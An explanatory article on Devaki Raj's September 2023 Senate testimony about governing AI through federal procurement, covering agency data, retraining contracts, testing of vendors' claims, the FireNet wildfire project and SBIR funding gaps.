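# Devaki Raj's September 2023 Senate testimony on governing AI through federal procurement

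## The hearing and the idea of governing AI through federal purchasing

On 14 September 2023 Devaki Raj, co-founder and former chief executive of the computer-vision startup CrowdAI, told a US Senate committee that federal agencies often bought artificial intelligence as though it were ordinary office software. She asked agencies to give vendors government data to train on, to pay for keeping models up to date after delivery, and to test vendors' claims before and after a purchase. She also wanted small firms to have a clear route from a pilot project to lasting funding.

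The Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs titled its hearing "Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement." Procurement, or acquisition, is how an agency defines a need, invites offers, chooses a vendor, signs a contract and checks what the vendor delivers. A government can influence AI by writing requirements into those contracts, without creating a new regulator. Conventional regulation was still some way off. Senator Richard Blumenthal told the hearing that he and Senator Josh Hawley had a framework for licensing and testing new AI models, which they had not yet turned into a bill.

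Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, had already held two AI hearings that year, one in March on the technology's promise and risks and one in May on its use in government. The committee's official transcript, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), covers two hours of testimony and questioning of five witnesses.

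### Raj and the other witnesses

Raj had worked at Google as a data scientist on maps and Android before she co-founded CrowdAI. From 2016 the company built no-code computer vision tools, which let customers train a model to find things in images without programming. It had mapped wildfires with the California Air National Guard and looked for drug traffickers' airstrips in South America. Its customers included the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which was then the Defense Department's AI office.

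Peters introduced CrowdAI as a government contractor since 2019, but Raj said a few minutes later that it first worked with the government in 2017. Her date fits better with the wildfire project, which she placed in 2018. Peters may have been thinking of the Air Force's selection of CrowdAI at a 2019 pitch event for quick contracts.

Raj said in *Written Testimony of Devaki Raj* that she represented CrowdAI and spoke "from the perspective of a small business and startup." By then CrowdAI belonged to Saab, the Swedish defense company. The trade outlet C4ISRNET reported the sale in *Sweden's Saab snags Silicon Valley-based CrowdAI* (2023) on 7 September, a week before the hearing. Saab announced that Raj would become chief digital and AI officer in the strategy office of its US subsidiary, and *Shaping the Future*, the company's account of her appearance, gives her that title. Raj mentioned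 the acquisition in both her spoken and written testimony, but not the new job.

Raj had lived through the startup troubles she described, but she spoke as a vendor, and by then as an officer of a large one. Any company that sells AI to the government, Saab included, gains when agencies pay for continuing work on a model. Her evidence came almost entirely from CrowdAI's own projects, as she acknowledged, and the committee heard no independent account of how those projects had gone.

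Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted agencies to define the problem and the values at stake before looking for a product. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet collection of labeled images, asked for disclosure by vendors and more public investment in AI research. William Roberts, who had run acquisition at the JAIC, a former CrowdAI customer, was now at the firm ASI Government. He argued for better training and wider powers for contracting officials. Michael Shellenberger, a journalist and the founder of the publication *Public*, said little about purchasing. Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, introduced him, and both men spoke mainly about government use of AI to censor speech online.

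### Where a buyer can set conditions

An agency that pays benefits might want software to flag doubtful claims for a human to check. It first defines what the software should catch, how many honest claimants the software may flag by mistake, and which records a vendor may see. These choices don't bind a vendor yet, but they limit all the later ones. Roberts compared the usual federal practice to a relay race in which the testers run the last leg. He said the JAIC learned to bring testers, ethics staff and end users into the planning.

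The agency next issues a solicitation, a document that invites vendors to bid and explains how the agency will judge the bids. This is the first point at which the agency can set requirements for vendors. To be considered, each bidder might have to run its model on a sample of old claims for which the agency already knows the right answers, or disclose where its training data came from.

The agency can also reward better answers when it compares bids, without turning anyone away. Roberts thought this and testing were the two most useful places to act. The JAIC asked companies for a quality-control plan showing how they would follow the Defense Department's five principles for responsible AI. It kept the request open-ended to avoid being too restrictive while it was still trying to attract companies. Vendors can decline to bid if they find the terms too burdensome, which limits the whole approach.

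The conditions become binding when the contract is awarded. The contracting officer, the federal official with authority to sign and manage a contract, can then enforce little beyond what it contains. The terms may settle who owns the trained model, whether the vendor can use the agency's records to improve products for other customers, and what the vendor must report when the system fails. Peters later tried to make a set of such terms compulsory for high-risk uses through the PREPARED for AI Act, which he introduced with Senator Thom Tillis in June 2024. The bill would have required contracts to cover the purpose and risks of the intended use, rights to government data, testing, documentation and the reporting of harmful outcomes, according to the committee's report, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024).

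When the software is delivered, the agency can repeat its test and make acceptance depend on the result. Once the software is in use, the claims begin to change as new benefits and new frauds appear. Roberts said that performance after award is "where it really matters," but that plans for responsible use tend to slip at this point because everyone is concentrating on whether the tool works. The agency regains some bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal. It can decline to extend the contract or let rivals bid, unless it has come to depend on the vendor for its own data or for a model nobody else can maintain.

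An agency has the most leverage before it signs a contract, but it learns the most about the software after people start using it. If the contract leaves out a later test or update, the agency has to negotiate for it with a vendor that already has the job. Much of the detail in Raj's testimony concerns this problem, as does Peters's remark that agencies must keep testing and adjusting their tools "past the initial purchase."

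### Peters's argument and two effects of a purchasing condition

Peters wanted these contract terms to influence more than federal purchases. In *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, Peters (2023) said that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. He gave no source for the figure, and a count of tools is weak evidence of how much agencies spend on them or how many decisions involve them. He also said that salespeople were inundating agencies with pitches and demonstrations, and that private industry had no standard way to evaluate AI for risk or trustworthiness. Because the government had to choose some way to judge what it bought, he thought its purchasing rules could shape standards "across the private sector more broadly."

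That argument combines two effects that need different evidence. The direct effect is that a contract condition changes the product the agency receives, and the agency can refuse a product that fails to meet the condition. This requires only a competent buyer and a vendor willing to accept the terms. The effect is limited to what the contract covers, so it does not extend to tools that agencies build themselves.

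The other effect is spillover, in which a vendor changes the product it sells to everyone because the government asked it to. This depends on the vendor's costs and on how much it wants the government's business. If a separate federal version is expensive to maintain, the vendor may prefer to sell one product that satisfies the strictest customer. If a separate version is cheap, the federal terms may not affect other buyers. Roberts pointed out that the federal government is the largest buyer in the world, which supports the case for spillover, but he was talking about purchases of all kinds. A company with millions of private customers for an AI product may have little need for federal ones.

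The effect on the commercial market also depends on the kind of condition. If the benefits agency demands a written account of how the developer trained the underlying model, the developer can give the same account to a bank or a hospital. If the agency instead demands good results on its own past claims, the vendor tunes the software to those claims, and the bank gains little. Most of what Raj asked for resembles the second demand, because it involves agency data, retraining on that data, and tests built around the agency's task. Such conditions could make federal AI work better without changing the commercial market much. Her proposal for government-wide testing standards might affect that market more, though she offered it as a way to check the claims of companies bidding for federal work.

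Li made the wider argument that the government should lead in the ethical purchase and use of AI, "setting norms for AI development and ultimately shaping the field of responsible AI." Neither she nor Peters, in their opening statements, gave an example of a federal purchasing rule that had changed a commercial product. When Peters closed the hearing, he said that each of the witnesses had emphasized how purchasing policy would shape AI across all industries, though Raj had not. She concluded that government missions are unusual and need AI adapted to them, which is closer to a reason for doubting that federal terms would carry over outside government.

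### The law in September 2023 and what became of it

Only one of the three measures that Peters cited in his opening statement was in force. The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), usually called the AI Training Act, became law on 17 October 2022. The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, had one year to provide a training program, so the deadline was a month after the hearing. The program was for staff who manage programs, develop and test systems, handle contracts and logistics, or estimate costs. They were to learn how AI works, what it can do for the government, what its risks are, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and how to reduce them.

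The Act placed no conditions on vendors and did not cover the Defense Department or the National Nuclear Security Administration. Raj praised it in her written testimony, although the officials who bought CrowdAI's software for the Air Force and the JAIC worked for the Defense Department. The Act runs until October 2032. In June 2025, House members introduced the *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* (2025) to expand AI training within the executive branch.

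The AI Leadership Training Act, which Peters introduced with Senator Mike Braun in May 2023, would have added yearly training for federal managers and supervisors on subjects including procurement, testing and auditing. The committee approved it nine to one that month. Paul voted against it, even though Peters had added material on censorship and surveillance after negotiating with him. In its report, *AI Leadership Training Act* (2023), the committee cited a warning from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that agencies relying solely on contractors for digital expertise would lose the ability to make sound purchases. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $10 million through 2028.

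The *AI LEAD Act* (2023), which Peters introduced with Senator John Cornyn in July 2023, would have required every agency to have a chief AI officer and large agencies to have governance boards as well. In the original text, the officers' duties included taking part in reviews of AI purchases. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2024. Neither the *AI LEAD Act* nor the *AI Leadership Training Act* passed the Senate, according to The Lobby News's trackers, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The PREPARED for AI Act, which the committee had approved by eight votes to three, lapsed at the same time.

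Much of what the AI LEAD Act proposed came about anyway, through executive action rather than legislation. Brookings, in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, reported that at least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024 under a Biden administration memo, and that the Trump administration kept the post in 2025. A later administration can withdraw a memo, which is one reason to want a law. In April 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte included provisions for the officers and their council in the *American Leadership in AI Act*, a package of more than 20 earlier proposals. LegiScan, in *American Leadership in AI Act*, lists the bill's referral to House committees on 27 April as the latest action.

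On 3 April 2025 OMB also sent agencies a memo on the purchases themselves, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The Digital Government Hub's *Example Automation + AI Policies, Standards + Guidance* describes the memo's requirements, which run from identifying risks and researching the market to closing out the contract. They include directives on monitoring performance and avoiding dependence on a single vendor.

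## Why Raj said agencies must supply data and pay for retraining

Raj first complained that solicitations often ask for automated systems that are ready to deploy. In her written testimony, she called "ready-to-use" AI a fallacy on which some companies and government programs had built themselves. Vendors sell good tools for building and running AI, she wrote, but the models are trained on public and commercial data that leave out many of the government's sensors, locations and tasks. A commercial off-the-shelf model therefore needs training on the agency's own data before it can do the agency's work, and it will need retraining later because that work keeps changing.

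### Domain shift and the case for agency data

Raj asked the senators to imagine using a model built for self-driving cars to analyze night-time drone video during a search and rescue mission at sea. Both jobs involve spotting vehicles, but a car's camera records them at close range on a road, while a drone records a boat from above, as a small patch on dark water.

Engineers call this problem domain shift, which means that the inputs a model receives in use follow a different distribution from the inputs in its training data. Developers usually test a model on images they held back from the same collection they trained it on, so the score estimates the model's average error on images distributed like the training data. The agency needs to know the average error on the images it will use the model for, which can be much higher even though the model hasn't changed.

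Suppose a model finds 95 percent of the burning area in forests but only 60 percent in suburbs. If 90 percent of the burning area in the test images is forest, the model finds about 92 percent overall. In a fire season when 80 percent of the burning area is suburban, it finds 67 percent. The agency could have predicted this drop if someone had scored the model separately on forests and suburbs. It could not predict a drop caused by a new sensor this way, because none of the test images would come from that sensor.

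Some shifts do not affect a model's task and so do not break it. Raj made the broader claim that most commercial systems break down unless they first learn about the setting where they will operate, but she gave no failure rates.

Raj's best argument for making the agency responsible is that some of the data is secret. She wrote that images can differ enough between satellites in a single constellation to cause problems, and that the differences grow when a model moves from commercial cameras to military drones or the spy satellites of the National Reconnaissance Office. A company can pay for more pictures of suburbs, but until it has a contract it cannot collect images from a classified satellite or even learn what they look like. The argument is weaker for an agency that wants software to sort ordinary letters, because plenty of public text resembles them. Raj also applied the argument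 to language models, saying they learn from very little government information, but she gave no example of one failing for that reason.

One of Raj's own products complicates the claim that every task needs its own dataset. Early in 2023 CrowdAI released a tool for monitoring military airfields that used few-shot learning, which teaches a model a new category from a handful of examples. Sometimes a single image or line drawing of an aircraft was enough. Raj said the tool worked for every air force in the world. A government partner still had to check it, because CrowdAI had taken the aircraft specifications from the internet and its staff were not experts on the Russian, North Korean or Chinese militaries. In that case the agency mainly contributed the expertise to tell whether the answers were right, which takes far less data than training a model from scratch.

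Raj wanted agencies to rank the tasks AI could help with and start preparing data for the most important ones before they needed a vendor. She praised the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, for spending years making its data machine-readable. She said the longest delay on CrowdAI's contracts had often been the wait for government-furnished data, which an agency gives a vendor for training or testing.

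Some of that delay is justified. Raj acknowledged legal, privacy and security limits, but wrote that CrowdAI had largely overcome them through "strong relationships" with its government partners. That offers little guidance to an agency that holds tax or medical records. Roberts told the senators that excessive protection of data had killed some projects, and that synthetic data had helped with health records, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's transcript. Sometimes an agency has to build a tool before it can share its data. Duquette (2025), in *Spotlight*, describes a California Air National Guard tool called Curtain, which filters the data attached to drone video so that the Guard can downgrade the video from classified to unclassified and use it in domestic emergencies.

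### The California wildfire project

Raj's fullest example began in 2018, when the JAIC hired CrowdAI to help the California Air National Guard map wildfires. The Guard filmed fires in infrared from MQ-9 drones, and analysts traced the edge of each fire by hand on a digital map. *FireNet* (Doshi, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) explains that tracing even one section could take hours. Fires can move through forest at seven to ten miles an hour, so a map could be badly out of date before analysts finished it.

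CrowdAI built a model called FireNet to do the tracing. The project depended on government expertise as well as government video. The team used about 400,000 video frames, roughly a quarter of which showed an active fire. Specialists from the Guard and CAL FIRE, the state's firefighting agency, agreed with the team on what counted as the fire's perimeter. Contractors then labeled the frames, and the specialists checked their work.

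The version in use processed 20 frames a second and had an F1 score of 92 out of 100. F1 combines recall, the share of the real fire that the model finds, with precision, the share of its detections that are real. A larger version scored 95 but processed only three frames a second, too slow for live video. Doshi and colleagues, who included Raj and staff from the JAIC and the Guard, reported only overall scores, with no separate results for a new sensor or a suburban fire. They found that distorting the training images helped the model up to a point, after which it performed worse on new footage. They suspected that the heavily altered images no longer resembled real ones. If so, a developer can't get the variety that agency data would provide just by altering existing images.

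According to Raj, the early models did extremely well in northern California's forests, where CrowdAI had government data. Then a drone with a different sensor arrived at a fire centered in a suburb. Neither the sensor nor the setting was in the model's training data, so CrowdAI had to retrain it. In her spoken testimony, Raj mentioned only the move to urban areas in the south. She did not say how far accuracy fell, how long retraining took or how much accuracy it restored, so her example doesn't show which change reduced accuracy more. The FireNet paper describes videos of fires around the country, so it may cover a later model than the one that performed poorly.

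CrowdAI had not known about the new sensor, but it had expected changes of that kind and written retraining into the contract, so nobody had to negotiate an extension during a fire, when a delay could be fatal, according to Raj. The example supports her advice about contracts better than it supports any particular claim about accuracy.

Raj also said that the project had increased map updates from one a day to one every 30 minutes. The JAIC (2019) gives good support for the once-a-day figure, writing that firefighters often received new maps only once or twice a day, and that a map was often at least eight hours old when it arrived. The 30-minute figure is Raj's own. In VICE's *Spotting Wildfires Is Slow, Manual Work. AI Could Change That*, a JAIC spokesperson said in 2019 that the system was still in testing and that manual mapping would remain as a backup. CrowdAI's *Automated Wildfire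 Mapping* (2022), a company slide deck, describes continuous use by the Guard and CAL FIRE through the 2021 fire season but includes no measurements of speed or accuracy from those years.

Even if the 30-minute figure is right, it measures the benefit of replacing hand-drawn maps with software and doesn't isolate the benefit of retraining. FireNet also wasn't the only way to get faster maps. Another California program, which used its own aircraft, aimed to map a fire's edge within five minutes of reaching it, according to comments the Orange County Fire Authority (OCFA, 2020) filed with state regulators.

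Raj expected a fully automated system, running in real time from the drone's sensor to firefighters' phones, before the 2024 fire season. The JAIC had described nearly the same system in 2019, and Raj (2023) had already called FireNet "real-time" in June 2023 slides for a federal advisory committee on mapping. She may have meant that the model kept up with the video, although the finished map still took half an hour to reach anyone.

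Later accounts do not show that the project met her deadline. In 2024 Saab described the maps as "near real-time." In April 2024, Smith reported in *Guard Employs AI to Battle Wildfires, Improve Disaster Response* on Project Theia, a National Guard system that gathers video from many aircraft and adds AI-generated map overlays. Guard officials expected to support California during the coming fire season and to have the system fully operational by the end of the year. Smith did not mention CrowdAI or Saab, so Theia may be separate from FireNet. In February 2025 Duquette reported that Theia had combined live feeds from several aircraft in a May 2024 exercise, but still described its use on wildfires as a future possibility.

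Theia offers some independent support for Raj's point about sensors. A Guard data officer told Smith that getting footage was an entirely different process for each type of aircraft, and that his team had to standardize the data attached to the video before running AI on it. He was talking more about file formats and location data than the look of the images, but a vendor with a ready-made model would have had the same problem.

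### What the contract would contain

Raj's example of ordinary office software was Microsoft Word, which an agency pays for once and receives as a finished product. For AI, she wanted contracts to include continuing updates or a service-level agreement, in which the vendor promises a measurable standard of service. She also wanted them to fund the infrastructure that retraining requires, which means storage, computing power, and a way to label new data and deploy an improved model. The government may have to own some of this infrastructure, since Raj said that much of the government data CrowdAI handled stayed on dedicated servers or in government clouds.

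For a project like FireNet, the contract might state which videos the agency will supply and by what date, who will label them, and what triggers retraining, such as a new sensor or a fall in accuracy below an agreed level. It would also set a deadline and a price for the work. Raj did not draft terms in that detail, but a contract that promised only "updates" would leave an agency with little to enforce, because a vendor could deliver a new version every month without ever training it on the agency's images.

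The Defense Department also faces a funding problem. Congress provides separate funds for research and development and for operations and maintenance, and officials generally can't spend one on the other's purposes. Retraining a model that is already in use looks like both. In December, Raj (2023) suggested that the department consider blending the two funds. She did so in *Statement of Devaki Raj*, written for a Senate forum on AI and national security, this time on behalf of Saab. Program offices would no longer have to argue over which account should pay for each update, but Congress would find it harder to see how much of a supposedly finished system was still under development.

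Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, asked who should own the intellectual property in an AI system built for the government and how an agency could update such a system safely. Raj replied that CrowdAI had worked through separate licenses with the JAIC for the architecture, the model and the government data. The architecture is the network's design, which is often public. The model is the result of training that design on data, and the data may be the only part the agency owned from the start.

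She did not say who ended up with which rights. On updates, she said that taxpayers should not buy "model 2.0" when "model 4.0" comes out weeks later. Lankford raised a similar worry, describing a weapon system that had arrived about five years earlier with software built entirely on a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer updated. But moving to a newer commercial model is different from retraining an old one. Model 4.0 may be better in general but not have been trained on data from the Guard's new sensor, in which case the agency has to pay for both the upgrade and the retraining.

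*Written Testimony of Will Roberts* dealt with ownership more directly. Roberts distinguished a system's input data from its output data, and trained models from untrained ones, and thought each might need different terms. Good companies may stay away if the government demands rights it doesn't need, but giving up the wrong rights can lock it into one company while costs rise sharply.

### Newer models, repeated testing and dependence on a vendor

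Raj wrote that every algorithm needs data specific to its mission, a claim that was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. General models that handle both images and text have since been trained on enormous public collections, and an agency can try one on a new task without training it. Her airfield tool was already a step in that direction. But a model trained on billions of ordinary photographs may have had very little infrared video from military drones to learn from, and public data can't supply it because the images are secret. An agency can test a general model on a few hundred of its own labeled images, scoring each sensor and setting separately. If the results are good enough, it doesn't need to pay for retraining. It still needs its own data for the test, so Raj's recommendation that agencies supply data holds up better than her recommendation that they pay for retraining.

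Retraining also makes the original test score out of date, because a model changed to handle suburbs can get worse at forests. Raj wanted to avoid contract delays during a disaster, which is also when agencies may be tempted to skip a test. In December she called for continuous monitoring after deployment, and Ghani had told the committee that audits must continue because systems change. But monitoring alone may find a bad update only after firefighters have used it. It would be safer for the agency to keep a fixed set of test images covering old and new conditions, hide it from the vendor, and run every new version on it before the switch. The agency can keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails. An automated test need not take long, though someone must first label the images from any new sensor.

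Raj's interest as a vendor is also relevant here, because each round of retraining can make a company harder to replace. Its staff learn the agency's data, and its software becomes part of the agency's routine. At the hearing, Ghani complained about needlessly long contracts and systems that do not let agencies get their data out. CrowdAI's no-code tools partly addressed the problem by letting an agency do the retraining itself, but an agency that does all its training on one company's platform may still find it hard to leave.

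Retraining is still necessary. An agency that refuses to pay for it can be just as dependent on the original vendor while using an older model. The agency would do better to buy retraining as a separately priced service, keep the rights to its data and labels, and secure enough access to the trained model for another company to take over. It can also pay for retraining when tests show a need instead of on a fixed schedule.

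OMB's April 2025 memo on buying AI directs agencies to settle data and intellectual property rights in the contract and to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. To reduce vendor lock-in, it tells agencies to seek knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and clear pricing. It also calls for vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. The limit on reusing data may raise the price of the retraining Raj wanted, because a vendor that cannot train its commercial models on an agency's data has to recover the whole cost from the agency.

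## How Raj would test vendors' claims and help small firms past the pilot stage

Raj's other two recommendations dealt with testing vendors' claims and helping small companies get past the pilot stage. Even an agency that supplies good data and pays for retraining can hire a company that cannot do the work, and a good test result does not guarantee a small company further funding.

### Moral hazard in AI bids

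Companies often win federal AI work by describing what their systems might do one day. Raj wrote that to compete, they must sell "the art of the possible versus the science of today." The officials who compare bids read white papers and technical proposals that they have almost no way to check. They may not know whether a company built its model for the task or downloaded it, or how the model would perform on the agency's own data. The government bears the cost if the project later fails, and the company, in Raj's account, risks only losing the bid.

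Raj called this moral hazard, the economists' term for taking bigger risks because someone else will pay if things go wrong. The term fits her complaint about who pays for failure. A buyer's inability to tell good sellers from bad ones before signing is a separate problem, which economists call adverse selection. A test before the award helps an agency choose a vendor, but it doesn't give the winner a reason to work hard afterwards, as payment tied to measured results does.

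The government's risk also depends on the type of contract. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, it reimburses the company's costs and adds a set fee, even if the product disappoints. Under a fixed-price contract, the company covers any overrun. Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) funds small firms' research and development in phases, and its sister program, STTR, funds joint projects with research institutions. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) found that the Air Force, a CrowdAI customer, used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts for 79 percent of its awards under the two programs in fiscal year 2021. It found no clear reason to use cost contracts so often for such small projects. Raj's description fits those contracts well, but it is less accurate for a fixed-price contract or for a company that needs a good record to win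 its next contract.

Freely downloadable models made the problem worse because they made a convincing demonstration easy to produce. Raj pointed out that anyone could download a detection model trained on millions of internet images. A company with little expertise could run one on clear photographs and show officials much the same result as a specialist would. She thought the models were great tools for many uses. An agency may do well to buy a service built on one, if it works on the agency's data and the price reflects how little the vendor had to build. But if the model fails, a company that only downloaded it may not know how to fix it.

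### Testing before and after the award

Peters asked Raj how agencies could avoid the hype around AI and spend money only on services that deliver results. Raj said CrowdAI had been one of a handful of Silicon Valley companies working with the government in 2017. By 2023 the field included large technology companies and startups with heavy venture funding, all hoping for federal AI contracts.

According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's transcript, Raj said agencies should have test data ready when they issue a solicitation so they could benchmark models before buying anything. She added that faster evaluation would cost taxpayers less.

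Raj did not go through the steps for testing vendors' models, but they are fairly simple. The agency collects examples of the task and labels the right answers. It gives bidders a few examples so they can adapt their models, and keeps the rest hidden. Each bidder then hands over a model for the agency to run on its own computers, which also lets the agency test on images it cannot release. Officials compare the scores and prices.

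Preparing for such a test is unpaid work, which is harder on a small company than on a large one. In her written testimony, Raj suggested AI competitions that would give participants favorable terms for commercializing their work, which could partly address this problem.

Raj wanted testing to continue after delivery because both the data and the model would change. She also asked the government to codify testing and evaluation standards across agencies. She wrote that each department thought about AI differently, which confused both officials and companies. A common standard could specify which measures to report and how large a test must be, while each agency used its own data. A small company selling to several agencies would have fewer procedures to learn. Raj told Peters that standards had to be tied to particular uses, so she was not asking for a single passing score for all federal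 AI.

### The airstrip model

CrowdAI built a model to find drug traffickers' airstrips by detecting long, straight dirt paths cleared of vegetation. Raj told the senators that the model found 100 percent of the airstrips but also flagged so many dirt roads that it harmed the analysts' work.

She gave no counts, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a region has 20 real airstrips, and the model flags all of them along with 480 stretches of road. Its recall is 20 out of 20, or 100 percent. Its precision is 20 out of 500, or 4 percent. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each detection, checking the full list takes about 83 hours, including 80 hours spent on roads.

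Raj concluded from her example that agencies need qualitative evaluation as well as numbers, but the example mainly shows the danger of choosing the wrong metric. When she said that the model "performed expertly" from a statistical standpoint, she was judging it by recall alone. Another statistic, precision, would have exposed the problem at once. So would the F1 score that the FireNet team used, which comes to about 8 out of 100 in the invented case.

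A tool with low precision can still be worth having. If analysts would otherwise spend 400 hours searching the images by hand, 83 hours of checking is a large saving. Developers can also usually make a model stricter, so that it flags only the places it scores as most likely to be airstrips. Suppose the stricter version finds 18 of the 20 airstrips and flags 80 roads. Precision rises to 18 percent and checking takes about 16 hours, but the analysts miss two airstrips. Only the agency can decide whether the time saved is worth missing them. It should decide before it writes the solicitation, because a vendor that has to guess may optimize for the number that looks best in a bid.

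Inspecting samples helps explain errors in a way that a precision figure of 4 percent can't. Someone who looks at 50 of the false detections will see roads and realize that the description of an airstrip fits a road just as well. The developer can then label roads in the training data to be ignored, or write a rule that discards any strip leading into a longer road. A reviewer may also find mistakes in the agency's answer key, which would make every score based on it unreliable.

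The perfect recall score may overstate the share of airstrips the model finds. CrowdAI could count only the airstrips that somebody already knew about, so the model may have missed others. A model can also get a perfect score on a small test by luck. One that finds 86 percent of airstrips on average has about a one-in-20 chance of finding all 20 in a test.

### SBIR and the gap after a pilot

Raj's fourth recommendation aimed to help companies that get through the early stages and then run out of money. Her preferred route into government was the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program. Agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research and development must set aside 3.2 percent of that money for the program. At the Defense Department, a Phase I award typically provides about $150,000 over a year to find out whether an idea is feasible, and a Phase II award about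 $1 million over two years to develop and test it.

SBIR does not pay for Phase III, when a company's technology moves into use. The money has to come from elsewhere in an agency's budget or from private customers or investors. But the agency can give the company a contract without a new competition, called a sole-source award, because the company already competed in the earlier phases. This saves several months of writing and judging proposals, according to the National Academies. Raj said these awards let small businesses compete with large prime contractors.

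Unlike a program of record, a pilot has no continuing line in an agency's budget. An official who likes a pilot may have no money to continue it, and the company still has to pay its engineers while the official looks for funding. Contractors call this gap the valley of death. Raj wrote that contracts could take most of a year to arrive even after the government had selected a company, committed the funds and authorized a sole-source award.

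The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has measured delays at an earlier stage. Its *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) compares open topics, which let companies propose their own ideas, with conventional topics, for which the agency defines the need. In fiscal year 2023, the Air Force issued 98 percent of its open-topic awards within the recommended 180 days, but only 36 percent of its conventional ones. Defense officials explained that the Air Force's innovation office, AFWERX, set aside time for contracting staff to work only on open-topic awards. The figures suggest that agencies can shorten some delays by assigning enough staff, though they do not cover the later contracts Raj seems to have had in mind.

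A startup that can't wait may become a subcontractor to a prime contractor, a company that already holds a government contract. Raj said this was one of the fastest ways to get federal work, but warned that startups eager for business can reveal how their technology works and give the larger company new ideas. She would rather have agencies buy directly from many companies than get new technology through a few large ones.

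There is some evidence that ideas move from small firms to large defense contractors. According to the National Academies, these contractors later cited 8.5 percent of the 271 patents that credited Defense Department funding under SBIR or its sister program, compared with 3 percent of the same companies' patents that did not credit federal funding. But a patent is public and protects its owner, so a citation is not a sign that the contractor took anything. Raj was worried about ideas that startups give away in meetings and proposals, and those ideas are much harder to trace.

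Large contractors also buy these companies. The National Academies counted 567 acquisitions of firms with such awards between 1990 and 2022, and major defense contractors made 95 of them. Saab similarly acquired CrowdAI. A company's eligibility for sole-source Phase III contracts can pass to its new owner, so a rule that Raj praised for helping small businesses can also benefit large ones.

### Did awards multiply while transitions fell?

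Raj told the committee that SBIR was struggling. Over the previous few years, she wrote, the number of companies winning awards had grown sharply, the awards had shrunk, and fewer projects had moved on to lasting funding. She suspected that agencies were credited for how many companies they funded, when they should have been credited for how many reached programs of record.

Her description of the awards fits the Air Force's Phase I program. In fiscal year 2018 the Air Force began offering open-topic awards of $50,000, and the next year the number of its Phase I awards nearly tripled to 1,047, according to the National Academies. But the average Phase II award grew between 2018 and 2023, as the number of awards more than doubled and inflation-adjusted spending on them rose from about $252 million to $996 million.

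Nobody can confirm that transitions fell. GAO judged the data on Phase III too limited and unreliable to compare how well different kinds of awards led to commercial use. The federal contracts database has a field for marking a Phase III contract, but officials can leave it blank. GAO had also found that it could not reliably match marked contracts to the earlier awards. Sales through a prime contractor are even harder to trace.

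As a substitute measure, the National Academies added up the other defense contracts that went to companies with these awards. From 2012 to 2020, the companies received $13.5 billion through SBIR and its sister program and $59.2 billion in other Defense Department contracts. The ratio of other contracts to award money rose over the period, which is some evidence against a decline in transitions. But the contract total includes work unrelated to any SBIR project, and the period ends soon after the Air Force's surge in awards.

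The same analysis better supports Raj's wider point that few pilots become lasting programs. Of the companies that won further defense contracts, 85 percent received them for research rather than finished goods and services. The National Academies rarely found the department buying products directly from companies that had won these awards, though they warned that some purchases may be missing because of poor records.

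Even a real fall in transitions by 2023 would have been hard to interpret. The National Academies cite an estimate that developing a component from an early proof of concept to a realistic prototype takes about five years and $20 million, so many projects from the 2019 surge would not have been ready, although software can move faster. The share of successful projects should also drop when an agency makes many small awards to untried companies, which may be reasonable if it finds a few good ones. Neither GAO nor the National Academies examined how agencies test the AI they buy, so their findings apply to SBIR companies in general and do not show whether better testing would help AI companies reach Phase III.

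### Transition milestones and the new SBIR law

Raj wanted contracts to include clear milestones on the way to a program of record. Her example was the Naval Air Warfare Center, which develops and tests aircraft and weapons technology for the Navy. She said the center put transition milestones in its SBIR awards, and she called its record "a shining example." She did not describe the milestones or say how many of the center's projects had reached programs of record, so her example does not show that the approach works.

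An ordinary milestone might require the company to deliver a working prototype by month 12. A transition milestone might give the Navy until month six to name the office that would use the prototype, and give that office until month 15 to decide whether to request money for it. The company would learn early whether it had a likely buyer. The office would also have time to plan, which it needs because defense officials draw up budgets long before the money arrives. But no contract can guarantee the funding, because Congress has to approve it.

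Congress has since adopted something similar for a few large awards, after letting SBIR lapse. The program's authority expired on 30 September 2025, and agencies stopped issuing new awards for about six months, according to Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). On 13 April 2026, President Trump signed a law extending SBIR and its sister program, STTR, through September 2031.

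The law allows "strategic breakthrough awards" of up to $30 million for companies that have already won a Phase II award. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) explains that each award requires an equal amount of new private money, federal money from outside the two programs, or both. At the Defense Department, a senior acquisition official must also commit to including the technology in a budget plan. This resembles the commitment Raj wanted, except that the official must make it before the company receives the award. The matching rule could shut out a small company that has no wealthy investors.

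Other changes may help more companies. The law provides for training contracting officers in Phase III awards and for more open tracking of the programs' results, according to Navy STP's *Spring 2026 Transitions Newsletter* (2026). That tracking could eventually show whether transitions are rising or falling. The Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) has started the Accelerated Research for Transition program to move strong Phase II projects into production and use.

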